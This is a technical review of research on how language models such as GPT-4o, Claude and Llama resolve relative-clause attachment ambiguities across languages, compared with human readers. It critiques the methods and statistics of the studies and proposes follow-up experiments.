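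GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet (both 2024) could not write such sentences reliably, because they broke some rules while following others. After a reminder that "the firefighter of the baby" was unacceptable, a model might produce "the toy car of the baby", which breaks two other rules. The linguists therefore put the sentences together themselves and used the models for ideas, first drafts in other languages, and checks of one rule at a time. In one check, GPT-4o flagged a sentence that was meant to leave open whether a preschooler or the preschooler's schoolfriend was learning to use the potty, because a schoolfriend is probably past that stage. The linguists changed "schoolfriend" to "brother".

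For the other languages, the researchers adapted the sentences instead of translating them word for word. In Spanish, they replaced "pregnant" with "in a state of pregnancy", because the adjective's ending would reveal the gender of its noun. The tooth fairy in one English set became a red envelope of money in Chinese. These changes keep the cues effective, but results for two languages come from partly different sentences.

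Lee and colleagues report no separate plausibility ratings, so nobody knows how strong each cue is. Even in the beard example, the cue for low attachment is stronger than the cue for high attachment. In "the daughter of the man", the man is an adult and the daughter almost certainly has no beard. In "the son of the woman", the son can be a small boy, so neither person is especially likely to have a beard. Other sets that pair a child with a parent may have the same imbalance.

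### People and three models in English

The researchers recruited 65 native English speakers in the United States online. They divided the sentences among three groups of participants, so about 22 people read each sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024) and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (2024). Each prompt contained a sentence, a question such as "Who had a beard?", two answers, and an instruction to reply with only 1 or 2. The models answered every question three times, with the answers in different orders, and the table gives averages.

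| | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear cue: high attachment (%) | 26.8 | 15.4 | 19.7 | 15.7 |
| High cue: agreement with the cue (%) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 57.5 |
| Low cue: agreement with the cue (%) | 88.5 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 95.4 |
| Swing in high attachment (points) | 52.6 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.9 |

Agreement can mislead, because a reader who attached low every time would agree with every low cue and no high cue. The last row, calculated from the two rows above it, measures how far the cue moves the answer:

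swing = P(high | high cue) − P(high | low cue)

The second term is 100 minus the agreement with the low cue. For people it is 11.5, so the swing is 64.1 − 11.5 = 52.6 points.

All three models therefore use world knowledge on this task at least as much as people do, and Claude and GPT-4o use it considerably more. Nearly all of the difference between these two models and people comes from sentences whose cue favors high attachment. Compared with the ambiguous sentences, such a cue raised the rate of high attachment by 37 points in people, 42 in Llama, 55 in GPT-4o and 57 in Claude. A cue favoring low attachment reduced the rate by 11 to 18 points in people and all three models, but the rate was already so low in the ambiguous sentences that it could hardly have fallen further.

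In their introduction, Lee and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as near-perfect for both kinds of cue. Their table supports this only for the low cue. With the high cue, GPT-4o went against the intended reading about 25% of the time, and Llama more than 40%.

The models also tended to miss the same cues. All three gave the unintended answer to the same 18 sentences. Since Claude followed every low cue, all 18 must have had a high cue. If each model had missed high cues at its usual rate but independently of the others, they would have shared only about three misses. Something about these sentences evidently makes the cue weak or hard to use, and people had trouble with most of them too. In 11 of the 18, between 10 and 18 people chose the unintended noun, compared with an average of about 8 for a sentence with a high cue. Lee and colleagues suggest that psychologists could use models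 to spot such sentences before running an experiment. The overlap is probably good enough for that, although it doesn't extend to the other seven sentences.

### Are models rigid and people flexible?

Lee and colleagues instead conclude from the same numbers that models apply world knowledge rigidly, while people interpret sentences flexibly. But they use "flexible" for two opposite kinds of behaviour. When they discuss the human results, a flexible reader is one who keeps to low attachment and accepts that a woman might have a beard, but in their general discussion it is one who gives up low attachment when it conflicts with world knowledge.

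Claude and GPT-4o were more flexible than people in the second sense but less flexible in the first. Llama was more flexible than people in the first sense, accepting the unlikely reading in 42.5 per cent of sentences with a high cue, against 35.9 per cent for people. Neither sense separates the models as a group from people.

The paper also points to the variability of people's answers after a high cue, with a standard deviation of 0.47 compared with 0.31 after a low cue. When every answer counts as 0 or 1, however, the standard deviation follows from the average p:

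standard deviation = √(p(1 − p))

An average of 0.641 gives a standard deviation of 0.48, and 0.885 gives 0.32. By the same formula, Llama's average of 0.575 gives 0.49. The standard deviations therefore provide no information about flexibility beyond what the averages already provide.

A simpler explanation is that people make more mistakes. Suppose they sometimes lose track of a sentence and pick an answer at random. After a low cue, they chose the high noun 11.5 per cent of the time. Half of all random answers land on the low noun, so at most 23 per cent of answers can be random. If λ is the share of random answers and p is the rate of high attachment when people are paying attention, then:

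observed rate = (1 − λ) × p + λ/2

Setting λ at its maximum of 0.23 and solving for p gives these rates of high attachment:

| | People, observed (%) | People, without random answers (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear cue | 26.8 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| High cue | 64.1 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Low cue | 11.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

With that one correction, people's answers are very similar to GPT-4o's. The correction assumes that people answered at random on almost one trial in four, which is a lot but not absurd for a 35-minute online task. In the 2010 experiment with the angler and the fish, people got 12 per cent of the filler sentences wrong, about what guessing at this rate would produce. Lee and colleagues also used filler sentences but don't report how accurately people answered them, so the true rate of guessing is unknown.

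Random answers can't explain all the errors, because people missed cues to high attachment three times as often as cues to low attachment. The remaining errors look like an ordinary preference for low attachment, perhaps helped by weaker high cues, and the models show the same asymmetry. In one sentence, a man visits "the baby of the mother who was in a stroller", and people often answered that the mother was in the stroller. They probably gave the noun next to the clause without thinking about it, as good-enough processing, which the paper itself cites, would predict. Lee and colleagues instead treat this answer as flexibility overriding world knowledge, but it seems unlikely that many participants pictured a woman in a stroller and decided to allow for it.

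The scoring also makes the models look more rigid. The human figure for each sentence is an average over about 22 readers, but a model gives a single answer to each prompt. A model that assigned the high noun a probability of 64 per cent in every sentence with a high cue would match the human rate exactly, but if it always gave its most probable answer, it would choose the high noun every time. Comparing the probabilities of "1" and "2" would remove this problem, and they are available for Llama, an open model.

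A direct test of flexibility would need context that makes the unlikely reading true. After a story about a bearded woman who works in a circus and her clean-shaven son, a flexible reader should attach the relative clause to the woman, while a rigid one would still attach it to the son. MultiWho presents each sentence alone, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation.

They also warn that the models' answers may reinforce social stereotypes. MultiWho can't show how far this happens, because it mixes stereotypes, such as who enters beauty contests, with plain facts, such as who gives birth, and the paper doesn't report results for each separately. The models follow cues in general more closely than people do, so the warning would be supported only if this gap were larger for stereotypes.

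In the paper's one clear case, however, GPT-4o seems to have avoided a stereotype and so missed a sound inference about age when it rejected the Chinese version of the cue about the boy and the midwife. If training against bias has this effect, instruction-tuned models should follow stereotypes less than their base models do, but follow physical facts just as much. Researchers could test this with MultiWho's sentences after sorting the cues by type.

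### Do Claude and GPT models differ?

*Missing the cues* (Scheinberg, Lee and Agrawal, 2025) tested eight commercial models in English, from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families. All eight strongly preferred low attachment without a cue. When age or gender made low attachment implausible, the Claude 3.5 models often switched to high attachment, but the GPT models rarely did.

This is hard to reconcile with MultiWho, where GPT-4o followed 74.3 per cent of the high cues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.6 per cent, a difference of less than two sentences in 96. GPT-4o was even ahead in the combined results from all six languages. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression to those results, and its coefficients show how each of the other models differed from GPT-4o. The table shows the coefficients converted to the log-odds of high attachment, so a negative number means more low attachment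 than GPT-4o.

| Difference from GPT-4o | No clear cue | High cue | Low cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.69 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.54 | −0.59 | +1.00 |

Claude differs from GPT-4o by nearly the same amount in all three columns. It favours low attachment more than GPT-4o does whatever the cue, but cues change its choices by about as much. A difference of −0.53 means that Claude's odds of choosing the high noun are about 41 per cent lower than GPT-4o's. Llama chose the high noun less often than GPT-4o when the cue favoured it and more often when the cue opposed it, so cues have less influence on Llama. A comparison based only on agreement with high cues would make Claude and Llama look equally insensitive to world knowledge, but only Llama is less sensitive to it than GPT-4o.

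Several things could explain why the GPT models showed the opposite result in *Missing the cues*. The most likely is the prompt, because Scheinberg and colleagues report that its format affected attachment. In MultiWho, just reversing the order of the two answers raised GPT-4o's agreement with high cues from 66 to 83 per cent. GPT-4o also had an advantage in MultiWho because the researchers had used it to help check the sentences, so they were more likely to rewrite a cue that it failed to recognise. Finally, *Missing the cues* describes GPT models in general, including GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model that MultiWho didn't test.

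Nobody has yet separated these explanations by giving both model families the same sentences in several formats. Until someone does, "Claude uses world knowledge and GPT doesn't" is too strong a summary, even for models from 2024.

In *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers with RC Attachment Ambiguities*, Kamerath and De Santo (2025) tested a subtler cue, the type of verb or noun in the main clause, on monolingual and multilingual models in Italian and English. Changing this cue can shift how people attach the relative clause, as when "works with" replaces "saw" in Italian. These models also varied in how they responded, and in general they did not capture human preferences well.

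### A weaker cue in Turkish

Many of MultiWho's cues nearly rule out one reading. For example, a stroller is for babies, and an interpreter can't be monolingual. Karakaş tested cues that only make one reading more likely, as with the fashion model and the bodyguard. The experiment used 40 Turkish sentences, half with cues favoring the high noun and half with cues favoring the low noun. Independent ratings confirmed that the intended reading was more plausible.

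People responded strongly even to these weaker cues. The 86 participants chose the high noun 26.3 per cent of the time when plausibility favoured the low noun and 65.2 per cent when it favoured the high one, a shift of 38.9 points. They also responded to differences in degree. The more plausible a sentence's high reading was in the ratings, the more often people chose it, with a rank correlation of 0.85. (The reported statistics imply about 17 or 18 answers per person and a correlation across about 20 sentences, so the human results may not cover all 40.)

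Karakaş scored the models by comparing the mean log-probabilities of two endings, one for each reading.

| | High attachment, low cue | High attachment, high cue | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 (2024) | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish (2025) | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (July 2025) | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | −20 |

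None of the models' shifts is statistically significant (p = 1.0 for Turkish GPT-2, 0.75 for the DeepSeek model and 0.58 for Qwen3). With so few sentences, a real effect could easily go undetected. A model that chose the high noun at exactly the human rates would produce a significant result only slightly more than half the time with 20 sentences of each kind, and about a fifth of the time with 10. The results therefore don't establish that plausibility has no effect on these models, but they do make an effect as large as the human one unlikely, at least for Turkish GPT-2, whose choices didn't shift at all.

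All-or-nothing scoring can also miss an effect, because a model with a strong preference for one attachment may make the same choice in both conditions even though the cue changes its probabilities. For Qwen3, Karakaş therefore also measured the difference between the two endings' scores. The preference for the high ending was on average 5.74 nats stronger when plausibility favoured the low noun, a statistically significant reversal of the expected effect (p = 0.027).

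The size of the reversal is suspicious. These scores are averages per token, and 5.74 nats is a factor of about 300 in probability for every token. A mild difference in plausibility should not have so large an effect in either direction. The two endings have to express different readings, so one may contain words that are much less probable whatever comes before them. A correction would subtract each model's preference after a neutral sentence:

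corrected Δ = [s(high ending | x) − s(low ending | x)] − [s(high ending | neutral) − s(low ending | neutral)]

Karakaş doesn't report such a correction, but suggests that instruction tuning could also cause the problem by making a model's probabilities too extreme. If either is the cause, the reversal isn't evidence of what Qwen3 understands.

### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

Karakaş argues that the language models may well have learned the relevant facts but fail to apply them when interpreting the sentence. This would explain how models can do well on tests of common sense but badly here. However, the experiment does not test whether these three models have learned that fashion models flee from reporters more often than bodyguards do. Turkish GPT-2, in particular, may not have.

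An easy control would be to test each model on "The fashion model ran away from reporters" and "The bodyguard ran away from reporters", much as Kauf and colleagues did with the nanny and the boy. If a model preferred the first sentence but still attached the clause to the bodyguard, it would have the relevant knowledge without using it. If it preferred neither sentence, it would lack that knowledge.

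Measurements of hidden states suggest that attachment cues have some effect on how models represent a sentence. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* compares ambiguous English attachment sentences with sentences whose meaning settles the attachment. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe how a set of points varies. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates in the room but an intrinsic dimension of two. In six open models, including Gemma 2 (2024), the hidden states had a higher intrinsic dimension for ambiguous sentences than for the others throughout the layers.

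One possible reason is that the models represent both readings when no cue favours one. However, the two sets of sentences also differ in vocabulary, which could affect the measure. Removing single layers from the models changed their next-word predictions about equally for both sets, so this test didn't identify a particular layer where ambiguity matters. A higher intrinsic dimension also can't show which noun a model attaches the relative clause to.

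### Why the English and Turkish results disagree

Cues moved the models' answers by 53 to 73 points in MultiWho and by −20 to +10 points in the Turkish experiment. The two experiments differ in cue strength, model size, language and method, and no model was tested in both.

Cue strength probably explains some of the gap. Even in simple sentences, models are worse at recognising unlikely events than impossible ones. But the drop there was moderate (13 points for MPT 30B, a 2023 model), so a weaker cue alone should shrink the effect without removing it.

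The Turkish experiment also used weaker models. The DeepSeek model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen3 uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion for each token, while Llama has 70 billion. Karakaş acknowledges leaving out the strongest models for Turkish. Qwen3 still does fairly well in the language, averaging 73.4 on a 2026 benchmark of Turkish tasks where the best of 27 open models scored 78.6.

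Turkish itself may be difficult for models. It expresses much of its grammar through chains of suffixes, which tokenizers often split in ways that don't match the units of meaning. Models also have less Turkish than English to train on. Word order is a less likely obstacle, because Japanese and Korean also put the relative clause before both nouns, and GPT-4o's swing in MultiWho was about 70 points in each, nearly the same as in English.

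The method may matter most. When a model is asked "Who had a beard?" and given the options "the son" and "the woman", it could choose the son from the question alone, without working out what the clause describes. The models don't ignore the sentence completely, since they usually picked the low noun when both people were equally likely. Even so, MultiWho may partly measure how well a model answers questions about plausible events. Comparing two endings tests whether the model applies its knowledge without such a question, but the result also depends on how probable each ending is for other reasons.

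Two simple experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to give models MultiWho's questions without the sentences and see how much of the swing remains. The other is to swap the methods, using endings to score Llama on the English sentences and asking Qwen3 direct questions about the Turkish ones. If Qwen3's answers then shifted towards the plausible noun, the reversed result would come from the scoring method.

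None of the models in these experiments dates from 2026. Newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed well with people when judging how plausible an event was, so they would probably follow more of MultiWho's high cues than GPT-4o did. That would make them less like people, who followed only 64 per cent. The Turkish sentences would be a harder test of how closely a model matches people, since it would have to favour the more plausible noun while still giving the other a substantial probability.

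## Do models attach relative clauses the English way in every language?

When no cue favoured either noun, the models in the MultiWho experiment usually attached English relative clauses low, as English speakers do. Speakers of Spanish, Russian and several other languages more often attach them high, at least in questionnaires. If a model attaches low in those languages too, it may be applying the English pattern, but there are other possible reasons.

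### Networks trained without English

Davis and van Schijndel raised the problem in 2020, when many researchers still studied recurrent neural networks, a type of language model that transformers have since replaced. They compared five networks trained on English Wikipedia with five trained on about 80 million words of Spanish Wikipedia.

Davis and van Schijndel used the agreement test described in the first section, which compares the surprisal of "was" after "the nephew of the teachers that" (high attachment) and after "the nephews of the teacher that" (low attachment). They used the 24 sentences per language that Fernández had given to people, and generated another 249,600 by putting very common nouns into sentence frames.

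In the generated English sentences, the verb was roughly twice as probable when it forced low attachment as when it forced high attachment. In Spanish, it was only about 1.2 times as probable, and on Fernández's own Spanish sentences the networks showed no preference. The paper's title says such networks "always" learn English-like attachment. That slightly overstates the Spanish results, although no Spanish test showed a preference for high attachment.

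Davis and van Schijndel tested whether these networks could learn high attachment at all. They invented a small language with 30 nouns and 14 verbs, and trained networks on 120,000 of its sentences. When every relative clause in the training text attached high, 20 such clauses were enough to make the networks prefer high attachment in new sentences. In another version, a tenth of the training sentences had relative clauses, some attaching high and some low. In every test sentence, the networks preferred low attachment when up to 40 per cent of the training clauses attached high, and high attachment when at least half did.

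The invented language may have made high attachment unusually easy to learn, because its other sentences gave the networks plenty of training in skipping a nearer noun. In "The nephew near the children was seen by the players", for example, the verb agrees with "nephew" rather than the nearer "children".

The networks were much worse at ignoring the nearer noun in real English. In "Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", only the boy can be boring, because "girls" belongs to a relative clause that has already ended. But the networks gave "was" a higher probability in the ungrammatical "the boys that the girl hated that was boring", where the nearer noun is singular. This preference was even stronger than in ordinary sentences. The networks seem to have learned something closer to "match the last noun" than a rule about attachment. However, two relative clauses in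 a row are rare in text, and Davis and van Schijndel didn't test people on these sentences. They estimated how people would do from an experiment on a different kind of agreement.

### Does text show how people interpret it?

Davis and van Schijndel then counted relative clauses with unambiguous attachment in Spanish text. Low attachment was 69 per cent more frequent than high attachment in Wikipedia and 21 per cent more frequent in news articles. High attachment therefore made up about 37 per cent of the Wikipedia clauses and 45 per cent of the news clauses. In the invented language, a high-attachment share of 40 per cent or less always led to a preference for low attachment, so the mix in Wikipedia could explain the Spanish result by itself.

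Davis and van Schijndel draw a broader conclusion from the mismatch with Spanish speakers. Text records what people write, but readers may use different information than writers do. They cite work by Andrew Kehler and Hannah Rohde, who argue that grammar and the topic of the sentence guide writers, while readers also consider how the events in a sentence are connected. The strongest form of Davis and van Schijndel's hypothesis is that no amount of raw text could teach a model to interpret ambiguous sentences as people do.

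However, the corpus counts for Spanish disagree. Gibson and Schütze (1999), in *Disambiguation Preferences in Noun Phrase Conjunction Do Not Mirror Corpus Frequency*, report a small count from 1996 in which 60 per cent of Spanish relative clauses attached high, compared with 38 per cent of English ones. The Spanish Wikipedia figure of 37 per cent is almost identical to the older English figure. The two Spanish counts differ in size, and probably also in the kind of text and the rules for what to include. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

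Gibson and Schütze support the idea that reading and writing preferences can differ, with evidence from another ambiguity. "The talkshow host told a joke about a man with an umbrella and one" can continue "about a woman with a dog", where "one" means a joke, or "with a dog", where "one" means a man. Readers were faster when "one" meant a joke. But in two million words of English text, writers more often joined the new phrase to the middle of the three nouns (the position of "man") than to the first (the position of "joke").

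Dutch once looked like a similar case. Dutch readers prefer high attachment, but Desmet and Gibson (2003) describe a 1998 count of newspaper and magazine articles in which low attachment was more common. Desmet, De Baecke and colleagues (2006), in *Relative clause attachment in Dutch*, found that the frequencies do match readers' eye movements once the count considers whether the nouns are animate and whether they are concrete. A single total combines phrases like "the servant of the actress" with phrases like "the roof of the house", in which attachment may differ considerably.

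This weakens the strongest form of Davis and van Schijndel's hypothesis. A language model has processed both nouns before it predicts the verb, so it could learn one preference for people and another for things. Their Spanish count doesn't separate people from things. Their generated sentences also contain phrases like "the system of the buildings", which might be why the Spanish networks attached low on those sentences but showed no preference on Fernández's.

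The networks may be more like Spanish readers than Davis and van Schijndel thought. Surprisal at a verb is more comparable to results from a reading task than to answers on a questionnaire, and in Fernández's speeded reading task, monolingual Spanish speakers also preferred low attachment.

### MultiWho in six languages

Lee and colleagues tested three newer models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024) on MultiWho's ambiguous sentences in all six languages. The table gives the percentage of high attachment when the high noun was the first of the two answers offered and when it was the second.

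| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, high noun first | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, high noun second | GPT-4o, high noun first | GPT-4o, high noun second | Llama 3.1, high noun first | Llama 3.1, high noun second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.4 | 23.2 | 14.7 | 25.3 | 10.5 | 20.0 |
| Chinese | 4.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 22.9 | 29.2 |
| Japanese | 9.4 | 37.5 | 39.6 | 28.1 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| Korean | 3.1 | 21.9 | 28.1 | 30.2 | 55.2 | 22.9 |
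| Russian | 24.0 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| Spanish | 14.6 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 49.5 | 62.5 |

(The paper arranges these figures by whether the answers follow the order of the nouns in the sentence. That order puts the high noun first in English, Russian and Spanish, and second in the other three languages.)

Most of the figures are below 50 per cent, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the models default to low attachment and fail to adapt to each language. Llama is the main exception. With the answers in a third, random order, it chose the high noun 57.3 per cent of the time in Russian and 55.8 per cent in Spanish. It therefore favoured high attachment in all three orders in Russian and in two of the three in Spanish. In the other Spanish order, its figure was within one test sentence of 50 per cent.

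Their conclusion also doesn't account for how much the languages differ. In their regression on all three models combined, the odds of high attachment were about 6.5 times as great in Russian as in Chinese, 5 times in Spanish, 3.4 times in Japanese and 2.5 times in Korean. English did not differ reliably from Chinese. The four languages whose speakers reportedly attach high therefore all rank above the two whose speakers reportedly attach low. The same is true of each model when the two orders in the table are averaged, except that Claude attached high slightly less often in Korean than in English. A model that treated every language as English would not produce this ranking.

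The sentences with semantic cues suggest that Llama's default preference changes with the language. In English, it followed low cues far more often than high ones. In Spanish and Russian it did the opposite, following 86 per cent of high cues and 73 per cent of low ones in Spanish, and 85 and 76 per cent in Russian. GPT-4o also followed high cues more often than low ones in Russian. The cues influenced the models in every language, shifting their choices by 48 to 79 percentage points across the 18 combinations of model and language.

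The order of the answers also affected the models' choices. In 16 of those 18 combinations, the model chose the high noun more often when it was listed second, so a preference for answer 2 explains much of the change. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Japanese and Llama in Korean. In Korean, Llama chose the high noun 55.2 per cent of the time when it was listed first and 22.9 per cent when it was listed second, so a researcher who tested only one order could have reported a preference for either the high or the low noun.

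A bigger uncertainty is how speakers of the other five languages would interpret these sentences, because the study tested only English speakers. The preferences reported for those languages come from earlier experiments with different sentences, and researchers still dispute some of them. The missing plausibility ratings also matter, because if the high noun happened to suit the clause better in more of the Russian sentences, the models would attach high more often in Russian without having learned anything about Russian attachment.

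### The same sentences in translation

In a study presented in December 2024, Lee and colleagues used sentences that were more closely matched across languages. They took Hemforth's sentences about the relative of the actor who drank, which already existed in English, French, German and Spanish. GPT-4o translated them into Japanese and Korean, and speakers of those languages checked the translations. The models had to identify the relative clause and then the person it described. The table shows the percentage of high attachment.

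| | English | Spanish | French | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 1 | 48 | 54 | 65 | 55 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 23 | 88 | 81 | 93 | 52 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 28 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 33 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 22 | 27 | 27 | 70 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 1 | 39 | 44 | 46 | 60 | 0 |

All five models attached high far more often in Spanish, French and German than in English. Some may have done so more often than people do. According to Lee and colleagues, the Spanish speakers who read these sentences preferred low attachment overall, but Gemini chose the high noun 88 per cent of the time.

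The models also reproduced one of the effects that Hemforth found in people. In Spanish, French and German, moving the two nouns from object to subject position cut the odds of high attachment by more than half. Clause length had a significant effect on the models only in Japanese, although it had affected people's answers, especially in German and Spanish. Longer clauses slightly raised high attachment in the models' Spanish, French and German answers, but the analysis combined five models with very different overall rates, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

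The Japanese and Korean results are much less reliable. Lee and colleagues excluded every reply that misidentified the relative clause, which removed 58 per cent of the Japanese replies and 54 per cent of the Korean ones, but less than 5 per cent in each other language. That left an average of about 54 Japanese replies per model. If the models identified the clause more easily in sentences that favoured one noun, the exclusions would also bias the percentages.

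The models sometimes replied in English to prompts in these two languages, and Lee and colleagues suspect that they translate the sentences into English internally before analysing them. They cite a 2024 finding by Chris Wendler and colleagues that representations in the middle layers of Llama 2 (2023) often resemble English words even when the task is in another language.

The replies are weak evidence for this. Lee and colleagues write that most of the Japanese and Korean replies were in English, but their counts show this only for Llama 3 in Korean. Gemini used some English in 7 Korean and 12 Japanese replies, and Llama in 2 Japanese ones. Claude and GPT-4o, for which they report no English replies, also attached nearly every Korean clause low. If internal translation produced low attachment, it should have done so in Japanese too, but four of the five models attached Japanese clauses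 high more than half the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that Korean differs because models have less Korean text to learn from.

GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its results are hard to reconcile. It attached high in 70 per cent of the Japanese replies here, but in only about a third of those in MultiWho. In Korean, it attached high in 4 per cent of replies here and 28 per cent in MultiWho. The studies used different sentences and questions, and Lee and colleagues' exclusions affected only one study. The percentages from either study are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o generally attaches relative clauses in Japanese or Korean.

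### Italian and the choice of main verb

Italian allows a more specific test, because people's attachment preference depends on the main verb. Italian speakers tend to attach the relative clause high after "heard", which allows a pseudo-relative, and low after "worked with", which doesn't. In 2025, Kamerath and De Santo tested models on sentences like "Maria heard the grandma of the girls who was screaming insults". In the Italian versions, the verb in the relative clause is either singular or plural, which settles the attachment. They tested two models trained on Italian, AlBERTo and GePpeTto, and three multilingual models, multilingual BERT, XLM and XLM-RoBERTa. All five date from 2018 to 2020.

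None of them showed a significant attachment preference in Italian, and changing the main verb made no significant difference. But the experiment had only 24 sets of sentences, and the results varied widely between sets. For XLM-RoBERTa, the standard error of the attachment effect was 3.1 units of surprisal. It showed a clear preference of 2.8 units in English, so a preference of that size in Italian could easily have gone unnoticed.

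Kamerath and De Santo also ran two experiments in English, on sentences like "Jim saw the son of the doctors that was having dinner". XLM-RoBERTa attached high in both, unlike English speakers. Multilingual BERT attached low in one and showed no significant preference in the other, and XLM showed no significant preference in either. Replacing "saw" with "shares the house with" changed how surprising the next verb was for some models, but didn't significantly shift attachment. At face value, these models don't reliably attach the English way even in English.

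That is hard to accept at face value because of how the studies measured attachment. Davis and van Schijndel kept the verb the same and changed the nouns, while Kamerath and De Santo kept the nouns the same and changed the verb. In all of Kamerath and De Santo's printed examples, high attachment goes with "was" and low attachment with "were", so a model that simply found "was" more likely would appear to attach high.

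Their surprisal values are also strange. Four of the five models learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so surprisal based only on the preceding words is an awkward measure for them. Multilingual BERT's surprisal at "was" averaged about 20 in one condition, which would mean a probability of at most one in a million for one of the most common English verbs, in a place where it fits. GePpeTto, the only one of the five built to predict the next word, had much lower surprisal but also showed no reliable preference.

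### Three explanations for low attachment

A model might attach low because it favours the nearest noun. In all the languages tested here, the low noun is next to the relative clause, whether the clause comes before or after it, so this explanation predicts low attachment in every language. It fits the behaviour of the English networks that matched "was" with a noun in a finished clause. It can't explain why newer models attach high so much more often in German than in English, since the nouns are equally close to the clause in both languages. It also doesn't explain why moving the same phrase from object to subject position affects attachment.

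A model might instead follow the frequencies in each language's text. Recurrent networks did this with the invented language, and the ranking of languages in MultiWho is at least compatible with it. But nobody has a good estimate of the frequencies. Developers of large models rarely publish their training text, the existing Spanish counts disagree, and the Dutch work suggests that an overall count may be the wrong measure. If low attachment is more common in Spanish text generally, as it is in Wikipedia, Gemini's 88 per cent is hard to explain without a more detailed count.

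Lee and colleagues emphasise transfer from English as the explanation. Large multilingual models learn from far more English than Korean, and might apply what they learned in English when they have too little evidence about another language. Fernández's bilinguals did something similar with their dominant language. The models' results on the translated Korean sentences look like transfer from English, but on the Korean sentences in MultiWho, only Claude's do. Karakaş found that models' preferences in Turkish often seemed to reflect a structural bias rather than plausibility, but that alone doesn't show that the bias came from English.

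Transfer from English can't be the whole cause, because the Spanish-only networks had no English training and still attached the generated sentences low. However, their preference was weak, and they were small recurrent networks. In a large multilingual transformer, English could still strengthen a low preference, or create one in a language whose own text would have led to high attachment.

An experiment could separate the three by training small multilingual transformers from scratch on Spanish and English. Researchers would vary only the relative clauses whose attachment is unambiguous, choosing sentences so that most attach high or most attach low in each language. Each explanation then makes a different set of predictions for ambiguous Spanish phrases:

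| Most Spanish clauses attach | Most English clauses attach | Prediction if models favour the nearest noun | Prediction if models follow Spanish text | Prediction if models transfer from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | low |
| low | high | low | low | high |
| high | low | low | high | low |
| high | high | low | high | high |

The causes could also work together, and the design would show how much each contributes. The shift in Spanish attachment from changing only the English clauses would measure transfer, and the shift from changing only the Spanish clauses would measure the influence of Spanish text. If a model still preferred low attachment when most clauses in both languages attached high, that would suggest a bias toward the nearest noun. Repeating the experiment with much more English than Spanish would test whether transfer grows when a language has less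 text of its own, as Lee and colleagues suggest for Korean.

The agreement test would suit this experiment well, because Spanish verbs have singular and plural forms and the models wouldn't have to choose between numbered answers. The test sentences should include both people and things, in case models treat them differently. Spanish speakers should read the same sentences.

A version of this experiment that needs less computation is also possible. Researchers could train an existing multilingual model further on English clauses that attach high, then check whether its Spanish preference changes. This would show whether the model's preferences in the two languages are linked, but not whether the original Spanish preference came from English, because the extra training could have created the link.

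## Which other English patterns do models carry into other languages?

English influence is hard to identify in relative clauses because researchers disagree about how speakers of Spanish or Korean attach them. The correct form is clearer in other constructions. For example, French speakers say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello", while "Je joue le violoncelle" copies the English wording and sounds wrong. If models often favour wordings copied from English, their low attachment in several languages may be part of a wider tendency.

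### Pronouns, word order and vocabulary

Spanish speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, because the verb ending shows the person. "Habita en Perú" is a complete sentence meaning "He (or she) lives in Peru". Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb. English normally requires the pronoun and puts the subject first. Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022), in *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, tested whether multilingual BERT (2018), which learned from more English than any other language, leans towards the English-like options. They collected real sentences of both kinds and calculated a ratio for each model:

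r = average probability of the English-like sentences / average probability of the others

One word, such as the main verb in Spanish, represented each sentence. Multilingual BERT's ratio was significantly higher than that of either of two 2020 models, one trained only on Spanish and the other only on Greek.

The single-language models are a necessary control because sentences with and without pronouns differ in many other ways. But they also learned from different text. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that articles in non-English Wikipedias are often translated from English. A model could therefore pick up English-like Spanish from Spanish text alone.

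Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) later studied what models write. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, they had six open models from 2024 describe 3,722 topics in English, French and Chinese, and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia entries. Their vocabulary measure is 0 when two sets of texts use every word equally often, and rises as word use diverges. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between model and human texts exceeded the difference between two sets of human texts by 3.7 points in English, 7.3 in French and 7.4 in Chinese. By this measure, the model's word choice is somewhat unnatural in English and about twice as unnatural in French and Chinese.

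Guo and colleagues also counted sequences of word types, because a distance can't show which way the text has drifted. The table shows how many times each sequence occurred among 40,000.

| Sequence | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Adjective, "and", adjective ("blue and white") | 37 | 4 | 22 |

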